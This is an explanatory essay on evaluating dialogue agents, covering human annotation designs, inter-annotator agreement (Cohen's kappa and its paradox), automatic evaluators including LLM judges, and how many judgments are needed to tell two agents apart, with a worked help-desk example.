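# Evaluating dialogue agents: the limits of human annotation and the errors of automatic evaluators

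## What is being evaluated, and who or what does the judging

A dialogue agent is a system that converses with a person over one or more turns, for company, information or help with a task. Examples include the chatbot on a shop's website and general assistants such as ChatGPT. Evaluating a dialogue agent means finding out how good its replies are, usually to make a decision, such as whether a new version should replace the old one. Developers can use annotators or automatic evaluators, both of which make mistakes. Annotators are people who read the agent's output and record a verdict on it, while automatic evaluators are programs that score the output without a person reading it.

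### Why replies are hard to score

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her new kettle leaks and asks if she can return it. A good agent might say yes and give the address, ask for the order number first, or offer a replacement. All of these replies could be fine, though they share almost no words. Researchers call this the one-to-many nature of dialogue. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives it as the reason scoring methods from machine translation work badly for dialogue. Nobody can write down every good reply to a customer, and collecting several reference answers instead of one only reduces the problem.

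An agent can also give six decent replies and still hold a bad conversation. For example, if it asks for the order number in its second turn and again in its fifth, each request would look reasonable alone. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that repetition and contradiction show up only over many turns. They also note, drawing on psychology, that people who judge a whole conversation tend to give extra weight to its beginning and end, so their overall verdict is not simply an average over the turns.

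Most help-desk work has no answer key, unlike tasks whose outcome can be checked directly, such as writing a program that must compile and pass its tests, or booking a table. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had AI agents of many kinds, not just conversational ones, in production or in pilots. Fifteen of the teams worked without any curated set of tasks and expected outputs. One team, whose agents helped clinicians obtain insurance approval, learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

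An evaluation also has to define what "good" means. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) collected 7,418 distinct labels for the qualities that evaluators were asked to judge in six years of research papers on text generation. Many are spelling variants of one another, but helpfulness, coherence and factual accuracy are different qualities, and an agent can improve on one while getting worse on another.

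### Asking people

An annotator can give a single reply or a whole conversation an absolute rating, such as "acceptable" or 4 out of 5, without comparing it to another. The annotator can instead make a pairwise comparison, choosing which of two replies or conversations is better.

Smith and colleagues tried all four combinations with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each worker played a character described in two sentences, opened with "Hi!", and chatted until both sides had spoken six times. For absolute ratings, the worker marked whether each of the agent's replies was engaging, human-like or interesting, and scored the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. For pairwise comparisons by turn, the worker saw two candidate replies after every message, one from each agent, and answered a question such as "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?"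 The chat then continued from the reply the worker picked. For pairwise comparisons of whole conversations, workers read two finished chats and chose between the speakers. The researchers also tried a variant in which workers judged chats that each agent had held with itself.

Absolute ratings give each agent its own score, such as the share of its replies that annotators accept. Pairwise comparisons give only a win rate against the other agent. The preference margin, δ, is the distance of that win rate from one half, so an agent that wins 60% of comparisons has δ = 0.10. At δ = 0, the annotators have no overall preference.

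### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

People often disagree about the same reply, and one person's judgment of it can change. Mehri and colleagues mention a team in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for conversational agents, that found annotators' scores shifted with their mood. So it helps to know how far annotators agree before relying on their verdicts.

The obvious measure is the share of replies on which two annotators give the same verdict. It misleads whenever one verdict is much commoner than the other. Two people who say "acceptable" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if neither of them reads the replies. Cohen's kappa (κ), which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

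$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each kept their usual acceptance rate but their verdicts were independent. The fraction's numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and its denominator is the most that agreement could have been. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance agreement, and a negative value means the annotators agreed less often than they would by chance.

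Say two annotators each accept 90% of an agent's replies, and they give the same verdict on 84% of them. By chance both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the replies and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = \frac{0.02}{0.18} \approx 0.11$$

That looks harsh for two people who agree five times out of six. But the percentages leave only one way for 100 replies to fall:

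| | Second annotator accepts | Second annotator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator accepts** | 82 | 8 |
| **First annotator rejects** | 8 | 2 |

Each annotator rejects ten replies, but only two of these are the same, and chance alone would have produced one. Their 84% overall agreement is therefore misleading if the goal is to find the agent's bad replies, because they barely agree on which ones those are.

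If each annotator had accepted half of the replies instead of 90%, the same 84% agreement would have given a κ of 0.68. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show the same effect in real data in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. They looked at two eye specialists who had judged whether 60 dogs were fit to breed. The specialists agreed on 88% of the left eyes, yet κ was 0.18 because nearly every eye passed. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, with the number of agreements unchanged, κ rose to 0.77. High agreement with a low κ is usually called the "kappa paradox" (*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*). A κ therefore means little without the acceptance rates beside it. The same is true when researchers compute κ between a person and an automatic evaluator.

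### Three families of automatic evaluator

Human annotators are slow and cost money, so a developer who wants to score an agent after every small change needs a program to do it.

A **reference-based metric** scores a reply by its similarity to a human-written reply. BLEU, the best known, counts the runs of words the two replies share. If the shop's reference is "You can return the kettle within 30 days", then "Yes, post it back inside a month and get your money back" shares no words with it and scores zero. The false reply "You cannot return the kettle within 30 days" scores much higher because it shares seven of its eight words with the reference.

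A **trained metric** is a model that has learned from human ratings to predict the rating of a new reply. Given the customer's message and the agent's reply, it might output 3.8 as its estimate of the rating out of 5 that an annotator would give.

A **model judge** is a general language model prompted to rate or compare replies. Researchers usually call this LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. The shop could give the model the customer's message and one reply and ask whether the reply is acceptable, or give it two replies and ask which serves the customer better. The criteria are ordinary sentences, so the shop can change them by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. The raw judge score is the share of replies the judge accepts, with no correction for its errors.

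The boundaries between these families are blurry. Yang and colleagues, who sorted papers by evaluation method, acknowledge that they may have counted some learned metrics as model judges, and that human readers did not always agree on which was which. Any evaluator also needs conversations to score. When no customers are available, developers can use a user simulator, a model that plays the customer.

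### From word overlap to model judges

Dialogue researchers first used metrics from other fields, such as BLEU (2002), which was developed for machine translation. ROUGE (2004) and METEOR (2005) measure overlap in similar ways. In 2016 Liu and colleagues showed that such scores were misleading for dialogue systems, and Mehri and colleagues trace the modern interest in the problem to that result. Trained metrics followed, including ADEM in 2017 and RUBER in 2018. By 2020 metrics such as USR had dropped the human-written reference and combined separate models for fluency, relevance and the use of background facts. Specialists at a 2021 workshop thought these metrics were better than word overlap, but narrow, unreliable on unfamiliar data and only moderately in line with human judgments. Then general language models became good enough to follow a written marking scheme. *Challenges and Recommendations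 for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) credits Zheng and colleagues with coining the term LLM-as-a-judge in 2023, and already calls the method dominant for many text-generation tasks. An ordinary model judge has only the information in its prompt, but the newest judges can look things up. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, by You, Cai and colleagues (2026), describes judges that can plan, use tools and keep a memory. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes their advantage to their ability to gather evidence missing from the prompt before giving a verdict.

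The most complete count of how often researchers use model judges ends in 2025. Yang and colleagues gathered 14,171 papers from four language-processing conferences and kept the 3,334 on generating open-ended text, about a quarter of which concern dialogue. Model judges appeared in under 1% of these papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation declined from 51% to 43% over the six years surveyed. The survey used language models to read the papers. On a sample of 110, their labels for whether a paper used a model judge matched human labels 95% of the time.

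The data do not clearly show that model judges are replacing human evaluators. After adjusting for year, task and conference, the researchers found that papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers without one. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used a model judge (37%) checked it directly by comparing its verdicts with people's.

Counts that reach into 2026 cover smaller fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 7 healthcare studies that used model judges in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) covers papers from 2020 to 2026 on how to measure a language model's uncertainty about its own text. To decide which outputs were correct, 26 of 67 papers used a model judge and 6 used people. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examines research on long-form text, and half of the papers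 annotated by hand for the study used model judges.

Companies seem to rely more on people than on model judges. When Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners with deployed agents between July and October 2025, 74% said they evaluated with people and 52% with a model judge (respondents could choose both). Only 31 answered the question, so the percentages are rough. The study's interviews are consistent with this, since every team that used a model judge also had people review its work, typically by sending experts the cases where the judge had low confidence and spot-checking some of the rest.

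### The help desk

Suppose the shop with the leaking kettle is choosing between agent A, which gives an acceptable reply 70% of the time, and agent B, which does so 65% of the time. Suppose also, optimistically, that everybody at the shop means the same thing by "acceptable". On 10,000 messages a month, B would leave about 500 more customers with a bad reply than A would, so the shop should pick A.

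The shop can't see the 70 and the 65, because those figures describe the agents over all the messages they might ever receive. It has only a sample of replies and the verdicts of some annotators or a program.

Pairwise comparison makes the gap look smaller still. Ideal annotators, shown one reply from each agent to the same message, would always prefer an acceptable reply to an unacceptable one and toss a coin when both replies are acceptable or both are not. The share of pairs in which only A's reply is acceptable is five percentage points higher than the share in which only B's is, and the coin tosses split evenly, so A wins 52.5% of comparisons and δ is 0.025. Even these annotators would pick B in nearly half of all pairs, and real annotators also miss faults. A model judge accepts some bad replies and rejects some good ones, so its acceptance rates would differ from 70% and 65% and might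 put the agents in the wrong order. The shop's manager has to decide by Friday, from a table of such numbers, whether A is better than B.

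## Choosing what annotators rate, and reading their disagreement

Whoever runs an evaluation must decide what the annotators will read and what question they will answer about it. That decision can change the result a lot. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, one chatbot's win rate over another was 93% under one method and 64% under a different one.

### A turn or a conversation, a rating or a comparison

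Rating each reply separately gives several ratings per conversation and shows where the conversation went wrong. A rating of the whole conversation can account for repetition and contradiction, but it may give too much weight to the last turns. In Smith's study, workers rated each reply and then the whole conversation, and their final ratings correlated more strongly with their ratings of later replies than of early ones.

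A developer can also build a conversation score out of turn ratings, usually by averaging them. Suppose the help desk gives five replies rated 5 out of 5, then a sixth, rated 1, that sends the kettle to the wrong address. The average is 4.3, even though the customer didn't get her kettle. *Soda-Eval* (2024) favours the lowest turn score instead, because a conversation with a critical error can't be good. But most conversations contain some weak reply, and in *Soda-Eval*'s own data this rule gave more than half of the conversations the same score, 2.

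Absolute ratings in principle let researchers add a new agent later without comparing it afresh against all the old ones, but in practice the scores drift. Smith and colleagues found that their scores depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because the pool of workers changed, so they collected ratings of all their agents at the same time. If agent A scores 4.1 in March and agent B scores 3.9 in May, the whole difference may be due to a change in annotators.

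A pairwise comparison avoids this because the same person judges both agents at the same time. *CausalScore* (2024) used comparisons because earlier studies had found that crowdworkers' scale ratings were of low quality. Its 16 annotators made 1,800 comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67. Alpha is interpreted much like κ but works for any number of annotators.

In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), annotators struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently, so the researchers asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each reply instead. At the help desk, if the two agents fail independently of each other, both replies are acceptable in 45.5% of pairs and neither is in 10.5%, so an annotator who cares only about acceptability has no reason to prefer either reply in 56% of pairs. A tie option helps in these cases. *EthicMind*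 (2026) offered one to annotators who compared whole conversations, and also hid which system was which and randomised their order.

Smith and colleagues tested these choices against each other in 2022. They compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with three variants. The first was the same model without its minimum reply length, so its replies were shorter. The second had only 90 million parameters. The third was trained on Reddit posts, with no further training on dialogue. The researchers expected BlenderBot to win each time and took a higher win rate to mean a more sensitive method. For absolute ratings, they repeatedly drew ratings of the two agents at random and counted how often BlenderBot's was higher. The table gives BlenderBot's win rates on the question of which agent workers preferred.

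| BlenderBot against | Pairwise, by turn | Pairwise, whole conversation | Pairwise, agents chatting with themselves | Absolute, by turn | Absolute, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-reply version | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Small version | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Reddit-only model | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No column is best for every comparison. The researchers suggest that a difference in length is obvious when two texts sit side by side and easy to miss otherwise. The small version differed so slightly from BlenderBot that judging whole conversations worked a little better than judging single turns. The Reddit-only model often gave replies that made little sense in context, which a worker would notice at once during a chat, especially when a sensible alternative appeared beside the reply.

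Some of the pattern comes from how the researchers analyzed the ratings. In the by-turn columns, they counted which agent won each conversation and dropped the opening turns, because this separated the agents best. If every turn counts equally and the first is included, the pairwise figures fall from 74% and 93% to 63% and 80%. BlenderBot won an unusually low 26% of first turns against its small version, possibly because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

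The bigger problem is with sensitivity itself. If workers simply like long replies, a method that makes length conspicuous will produce a high win rate whether or not the longer replies are better. The first row therefore doesn't show whether a method is good at detecting quality or at triggering a preference for length.

Comparing the labour involved didn't settle the matter either. For each pair of agents and each question, the researchers collected about 5.7 hours of work for by-turn comparisons and 6.0 hours for comparisons of whole conversations. Absolute ratings took 4.4 hours per agent, but covered all three questions (preference, humanness and interest) at both levels. Two agents and three questions took about 9 hours with absolute ratings and 17 or 18 with either kind of comparison. But these are the hours the researchers happened to collect. The hours needed to establish a difference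 roughly followed the win rates, so the method that needed the least work changed from row to row. Mixing one by-turn comparison with every five self-chat comparisons was a compromise that gave 80%, 54% and 69%, and it was never the best method.

The researchers acknowledge that three pairs of old chatbots can't support a general rule. For the help desk, the first two rows are probably more relevant, since neither A nor B is likely to talk nonsense. They suggest that the manager should worry about length if she uses comparisons, and should expect any method to have difficulty detecting a small difference.

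### One verdict or several

An overall rating is closest to what a customer feels, but each annotator decides privately how much politeness, accuracy and speed should count. Rating separate criteria shows what to fix, but it costs more and tires annotators. Mehri and colleagues warn that a long list of criteria makes each judgment harder. They also cite three papers that asked about roughly the same quality under different names: fluency, readability and grammaticality.

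Annotators may not distinguish between the criteria unless the layout helps them. In Smith's turn-by-turn pairwise comparisons, where workers answered one question at a time, win rates generally didn't vary much with the question. In the absolute task, the three questions appeared side by side, and workers marked 70% of BlenderBot's replies as engaging but only 44% as interesting. The researchers suspect that the side-by-side layout helped workers tell the criteria apart. Their comparisons of whole conversations are evidence against this. Workers there also answered one question at a time, but BlenderBot's win rate over the Reddit-only model was 70% on preference and 54% on humanness.

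A developer can ask an even narrower question, such as whether a reply contradicts an earlier turn. Finch and colleagues' ABC-Eval (2023) uses labels for specific behaviours like this. Annotators need much less personal judgment to answer "did the agent ask for the order number twice?" than "was the agent good?". *Interaction Matters* (2024) took a similar approach to conversations by learners of English. Annotators followed a written guide, marked the exact words that showed each feature, and reached agreement above 0.6. Agreement also exceeded 0.6 on broader labels for whole conversations, such as how well speakers managed the topic, so the guide may have helped as much as the narrow labels did.

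For the help desk, it seems reasonable to start by asking annotators whether each reply is acceptable, yes or no, and adding two or three specific checks, such as whether the reply states the returns policy correctly. The overall verdict determines the choice between A and B, and the checks help explain the verdict.

### Whose conversation, and whose judgment

An annotator who chats with the agent can follow up on a vague answer and will notice when the agent ignores her. But no two people have the same chat, and if each conversation has only one judge, nobody can measure agreement between annotators. With transcripts, any number of annotators can judge the same conversation. They can also compare a new agent's transcripts with those saved from an old one. Smith and colleagues point out that people may find it harder to judge a conversation they took no part in. Smith and colleagues are more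 sceptical of conversations an agent holds with itself, because no person steers them, even though these gave the highest preference win rate in the comparison on length.

Crowdworkers are easy to hire in large numbers. According to earlier studies that both Mehri's and Smith's teams review, trained specialists tend to agree with each other more and distinguish better between agents, but they are scarce, and other researchers can't easily repeat the work with the same people. Some questions can only be answered by raters with the relevant knowledge. A crowdworker can judge whether a reply about a leaking kettle is clear, but not whether the shop accepts returns after 30 days, unless the task includes the policy.

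Neither group consists of customers, and agreement among specialists may partly reflect shared training. Real users would be better judges of what they want, but their behaviour is hard to interpret. For example, long chats can be a good sign for a companion chatbot, but at a help desk they may mean that the agent can't find information such as an address.

### What low agreement can mean

Specialists also disagree about how human-like a reply is. In *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), three specialists rated 712 replies from four models in open-ended conversation, giving each reply 0 for a fatal fault, 1 for poor or 2 for good on human-likeness. All three gave the same score to 364 replies (51.1%).

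Unanimity is a demanding standard. If every reply had a correct score and each of the three specialists independently missed it one time in five, all three would be right on only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of replies. A low rate of unanimous agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that human-likeness is a matter of opinion.

Lin and colleagues trace the specialist annotators' disagreements to style (length, tone, stock phrases), to how each annotator read the user's feelings or intentions, and to how far the agent should go in offering advice or extending the topic. One annotator may find a brief reply cold, while another finds it tactful. They argue that neither is wrong. They therefore put the replies that all the annotators agreed on in a "consensus zone", where a model judge must match the human score, and the rest in a "divergence zone", where its score need only be reasonable.

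This seems right in principle, since it makes little sense to mark a judge wrong for agreeing with one of three thoughtful people. But the sorting depends on whether the annotators disagreed, not why, so a single specialist's misclick can move a reply into the divergence zone. And for 348 of the 712 replies, the judge only has to be "reasonable", which is a weak standard.

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme case. It tested whether models become more helpful once a user explains that a suspicious-looking request is harmless. A language model wrote the user's turns, and 38 crowdworkers rated whether they sounded natural on a four-point scale from "completely" to "not at all", with three people judging each turn. By majority, 82.1% of 421 turns were natural, and only 2.6% were judged unnatural by all three annotators. Yet agreement between annotators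 was barely above chance (κ = 0.057).

Some of this is the kappa paradox, because most verdicts were favourable. But the annotators' shared judgment was also weak. If each annotator had rejected 27% of the turns at random, a majority would still have found about 82% of the turns natural, and all three would have rejected about 8 of the 421. The real annotators all rejected about 11. A high majority figure can therefore come from annotators who barely agree on which turns are bad.

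Annotators called from 11.9% to 100% of their turns natural. Each judged about 33 turns, so chance differences in which turns they saw would give their rates a standard deviation of roughly 8 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 17.5 points, so some annotators were stricter than others. But strictness alone can't explain their disagreement. If they had ranked the turns alike and differed only in strictness, all three annotators who judged a turn would have agreed in rejecting the few worst turns far more often than they did.

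Zheng and colleagues interpret the disagreement as more about degree than substance, because only 14.2% of disagreements were between "completely natural" and "not at all natural". This is partly fair, but they calculated κ after merging the four grades into two, which removed any dispute between "completely" and "mostly". The remaining disputes were over whether a turn was natural at all. The 82.1% may still serve as a rough average of opinion, but the labels are not reliable enough for picking out unnatural turns to delete.

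Clearer criteria might have helped. *Who's Asking?* (Kaur, Ayad and colleagues, 2025) also used three crowdworkers per item to check machine-written user messages, which were questions about recovery from opioid addiction. The annotators judged each message on five defined criteria, such as whether it could pass for a human's, and their agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.99. Those figures are Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from κ and stays high when one verdict dominates. The two annotators in the earlier worked example, whose κ was 0.11, have an AC1 of 0.80. A rough conversion puts Zheng's annotators at an AC1 of about 0.4, so Kaur's did agree more, but the difference is much smaller than the one between the published coefficients.

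### Carelessness, confusion and taste

Annotators may disagree because one of them wasn't paying attention, because they understood the question differently, or because they want different things from a reply. These causes can all produce the same agreement score (κ), so identifying the cause requires other evidence.

Careless annotators often change their verdict when shown the same reply a week later, and they miss easy cases as well as hard ones. Before their by-turn comparisons, Smith and colleagues screened workers with four pairs of replies in which one was clearly better, and gave them two attempts to get all four right. Afterwards they removed everything from any worker who, for example, averaged fewer than three words per message, kept repeating the first message, or greeted the agent again after the fixed "Hi!". Careful annotators can also become careless when they are tired. Khayrallah,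 Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot*, asked crowdworkers to write several possible replies to each of ten short conversations, and the workers wrote fewer per conversation as the task went on. Rating is easier than writing, but shorter sessions are a simple precaution against fatigue.

Confusion about the instructions produces a different pattern of disagreement. Suppose the agent answers the kettle complaint with "Please give me your order number." One annotator accepts this because it moves things along. Another rejects it because the customer still doesn't know whether she can return the kettle. Each will give the same verdict next week, and they will agree about most other replies. Their disagreements are concentrated on one type of reply, so adding a sentence about requests for information to the instructions should remove most of them. If the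 manager instead removes the annotator in the minority, she may lose the more careful reader.

Differences in taste also recur, but explaining the task doesn't remove them. Smith's workers had to justify their choice at each turn. Those who picked BlenderBot's longer replies used words like "detailed" and "information", while those who picked the shorter ones wrote "simple", "short" and "direct". Both groups had understood the question. The manager could force agreement by ruling that short replies are better, but the evaluation would then measure how well annotators follow her rule, which customers haven't read. It makes more sense to recruit annotators who resemble the customers and to report how they split.

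Zheng's published figures don't show which cause was responsible. An annotator who accepted 11.9% of the turns could have read the scale upside down or been very strict, and one who accepted 100% could have clicked the top option every time or been generous. Repeating a few turns and asking annotators for their reasons would have helped distinguish these cases.

Whether a majority vote helps also depends on why the annotators disagree. If three annotators each make careless mistakes on 10% of replies, independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. If they disagree because of confusion, the result reflects whichever interpretation two of the three happened to share, and another three annotators might reverse it. If they differ in taste, the vote discards the preferences of a minority that may represent a large share of the customers.

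That could mislead the shop. Suppose three annotators judge 100 replies from each agent, and the majority verdicts come out at exactly 70% and 65%.

| | How the annotators voted | Accepted by majority | Share of all individual verdicts that accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 replies accepted 2 to 1; 30 rejected 3 to 0 | 70% | 47% |
| Agent B | 65 replies accepted 3 to 0; 35 rejected 2 to 1 | 65% | 77% |

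A wins on majority verdicts, but a far larger share of the people who read B's replies liked them. If the dissenting verdicts are mistakes, the manager should trust the majority. If they reflect differences in taste and the annotators resemble the customers, she should pick B. She can't see that she has this choice from a report that gives only the majority verdicts, so she should ask for the individual ones.

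### What instructions, pay and feedback change

Mehri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which question wording affected how well an evaluation separated agents, and better task descriptions improved the annotation. Payment also had an effect. One team, whose method Smith and colleagues adopted, tried several wordings and kept those with the highest agreement. This is a sensible way to weed out confusing questions, but agreement shouldn't be the only goal. Annotators would agree almost perfectly on whether A and B are polite, but that wouldn't help the manager decide which to buy.

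Decent screening and pay don't produce agreement on their own. Zheng's annotators earned $12 an hour, spoke English as their main language and had 99% approval rates on earlier jobs.

The IBM study *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of feedback. It followed two groups of annotators for about a year. They wrote test conversations instead of rating them. They questioned an agent that answers from retrieved documents, checked the documents and corrected the answers. Seven annotators worked inside IBM, were paid by the hour and could message the researchers directly. Forty worked for an outside company, were paid per accepted conversation and got all their feedback through an intermediary.

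In the pilot, annotators inside and outside IBM did similar work, but their questions were too easy for the agent. Insiders corrected 1.5 answers per conversation and outsiders 1.1. The researchers then asked both groups for harder questions. Corrections rose to 7.0 per conversation for insiders and 3.0 for outsiders, and the insiders' conversations doubled in length while the outsiders' barely grew. Insiders typically spent 60 to 75 minutes on a conversation, compared with 30 to 45 for outsiders. At the final review, 87% of the insiders' conversations passed, compared with 69% of the outsiders'.

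Rosenthal and colleagues credit the direct contact. The pilots support this explanation, because the groups produced similar work even though they already differed in pay and experience. But pay may have started to matter only once the task got harder. Reading every document twice lowers the hourly earnings of annotators paid per conversation, but not of those paid by the hour. The reviewers were also the inside annotators, who may have favoured their own group's way of working. The researchers say this was not a controlled experiment, and it can't separate the effects of feedback and pay.

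Practice seems to be a poor substitute for feedback. Ten of the 24 outside annotators who answered a survey had written more than 100 conversations, and three of those ten still described the steps in the wrong order. The inside annotators also gave the researchers feedback about what confused them. The researchers used it to rewrite the guide for the outside annotators, who were making the same mistakes but had no direct way to ask about them.

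The shop can copy this on a small scale. The manager could have every annotator judge the same 30 replies, show them a few again later in the session, and go through the disagreements with the group. Some will turn out to be slips, and others will need a new line in the instructions. Any disagreements left after a second round are probably matters of taste, and she should keep those verdicts as they are.

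## Counting the human judgments needed, and how long they stay valid

Even careful annotators can put two agents in the wrong order if they judge too few replies. Suppose the help desk's manager has 100 replies rated from each agent. A really is better, by 70% to 65%, but the luck of which messages she picked will put B ahead about one time in five. More judgments make this less likely, and how many she needs depends mostly on how small a difference she wants to detect.

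### A formula for pairwise comparisons

Suppose annotators compare agents A and B *n* times, and the probability that they prefer A is near one half each time. A's observed win rate will vary from one batch of *n* comparisons to another with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 comparisons.

The manager can go wrong in two ways. She might announce a winner when annotators have no preference overall. By convention researchers accept a 5% risk of this (the significance level), which means announcing a winner only if the observed win rate is more than 1.960 standard deviations from one half. She might also miss a real preference. To catch it 90% of the time (the power of the test), she needs the true win rate to lie another 1.282 standard deviations beyond that cutoff, because a normally distributed quantity falls further than that below its mean 10% of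 the time. So δ has to equal 3.242 standard deviations:

$$\delta = \frac{3.242}{2\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{3.242^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough* (Lee, 2026) applies this standard formula to a model that wins 56% of its comparisons. With δ = 0.06, the formula gives 2.63/0.06², or about 731 judgments.

| True win rate | δ | Judgments needed |
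|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 |
| 52.5% | 0.025 | 4,208 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 26,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. The formula also gives the smallest margin that an evaluation with *n* judgments will detect 90% of the time, which is 1.62/√n. For 500 judgments that is 0.073, so an evaluation of that size would miss a true win rate of 55% about four times in ten. If it finds no significant difference, the agents may still differ by an amount the shop cares about. Lee recommends publishing this detectable margin next to the win rate, which seems right, because readers otherwise tend to take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference".

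The manager doesn't know δ before she starts. Lee suggests estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, and the 56% in the example comes from a pilot of 50. But the win rate from 50 judgments has a standard deviation of 7 points. A true win rate of 50% or 65% could easily have produced that 56%, and at 65% the formula gives only 117 judgments. A pilot this small can reveal a very large difference or a confusing instruction, but the manager can't use it to determine whether she needs hundreds of judgments or thousands. She would do better to calculate the number from the smallest difference that would change her decision.

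### What the help desk would need

With absolute ratings, each agent has its own acceptance rate, and both rates are uncertain. The same reasoning gives the number of ratings per agent:

$$n = \frac{3.242^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A - p_B)^2} = \frac{10.51 \times (0.21 + 0.2275)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}840$$

Telling 70% from 65% therefore takes about 1,840 conversations per agent, with one reply rated in each. If the manager rated all six replies in each conversation, she would need more ratings in total, because replies in one conversation tend to succeed or fail together, for instance when the agent misunderstood the problem at the start. If *m* replies from each conversation have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ compared with independent ratings. With six replies and a correlation of 0.2 (a made-up but plausible figure), the factor is 2, so she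 would need twice as many ratings per agent (3,680) from a third as many conversations (about 613).

Without a tie button, comparisons look much worse, because the help desk's δ of 0.025 requires 4,208 of them. A tie button keeps annotators from having to choose at random between equally good replies. If the agents fail independently, only A's reply is acceptable in 24.5% of pairs and only B's in 19.5%. A then wins 55.7% of the decisive votes, and the manager needs about 815 such votes. Since 44% of pairs are decisive, she has to show annotators about 1,850 pairs, less than half as many as without the button.

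That is almost the same effort as the 1,840 rated conversations per agent. Comparisons need fewer pairs if the agents tend to fail on the same messages, as they might if both struggle with an unclear returns policy. Suppose only A's reply is acceptable in 15% of pairs and only B's in 10%. The gap is still five points, but A now wins 60% of the decisive votes, and about 1,050 pairs are enough. The same reduction is possible with absolute ratings if both agents answer the same messages and the analysis matches the replies message by message.

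All these figures are for a manager who wants strong evidence that a difference exists, which is more than she needs to choose between the agents. With 500 rated conversations per agent, a significance test would detect the five-point gap only 39% of the time, but A would have the higher score about 95% of the time. If the shop has to buy one of the two and they cost the same, she can take the agent with the higher score. The larger sample makes sense if B is already installed and expensive to replace, or if A's vendor wants to advertise that A is better.

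### Near-ties on Chatbot Arena

The best public evidence on how often real models are this close comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that the research organisation LMSYS ran in 2023 and 2024. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how it worked then. A visitor typed a prompt and saw answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor could continue the conversation before voting that one answer was better, that they tied, or that both were bad. The site chose which models to show and revealed their names only after the vote. LMSYS turned the votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single score and predicts how often one model beats another from the difference between their scores.

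Lee analyzed the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, many of which were easy to separate. At the median margin of 0.32, the better model won about 82% of the time, and 26 judgments would have been enough to separate the two models. But six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less. With so few pairs, any share between about 8% and 34% would fit the data.

Lee writes that these near-ties need 500 or more judgments. This figure matches the median margin of the six near-ties, 0.072, for which the formula gives about 506. Roughly half of them therefore need fewer than 500 judgments, and half need more. A pair exactly at the 0.10 boundary needs 263, which Lee rounds to about 300 elsewhere.

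Lee also finds close contests on BigCodeArena, where voters can run the programs that models write. There, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) had margins of 0.10 or less. That figure is less reliable than the Arena figure because the analysis included pairs with as few as ten decisive votes. With ten votes, a model with a true win rate of 70% will win between four and six about a third of the time, and the analysis would count the pair as near-tied. The Arena figure deserves more weight because it is based on at least 200 votes per pair. It may still understate how often developers face close contests, since they mostly compare a new version with the one it would replace, and seldom a strong model with a weak one.

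The calculation also understates the number of votes needed because it counts only decisive ones. Voters declare ties more often when models are close. The median tie rate was 21.1% among near-tied pairs, compared with 11.4% among all 34 pairs. At a 21.1% tie rate, collecting 506 decisive votes takes about 640 votes.

It also treats the judgments as independent of one another. Lee shows that at a margin of 0.05, 1,051 independent judgments are enough. If every pair of judgments had a correlation of just 0.0001, the number would rise to 1,174, and at 0.001 no number would be enough, because shared errors don't average out. For example, if the instructions lead every annotator to overrate long replies, adding annotators won't remove that error.

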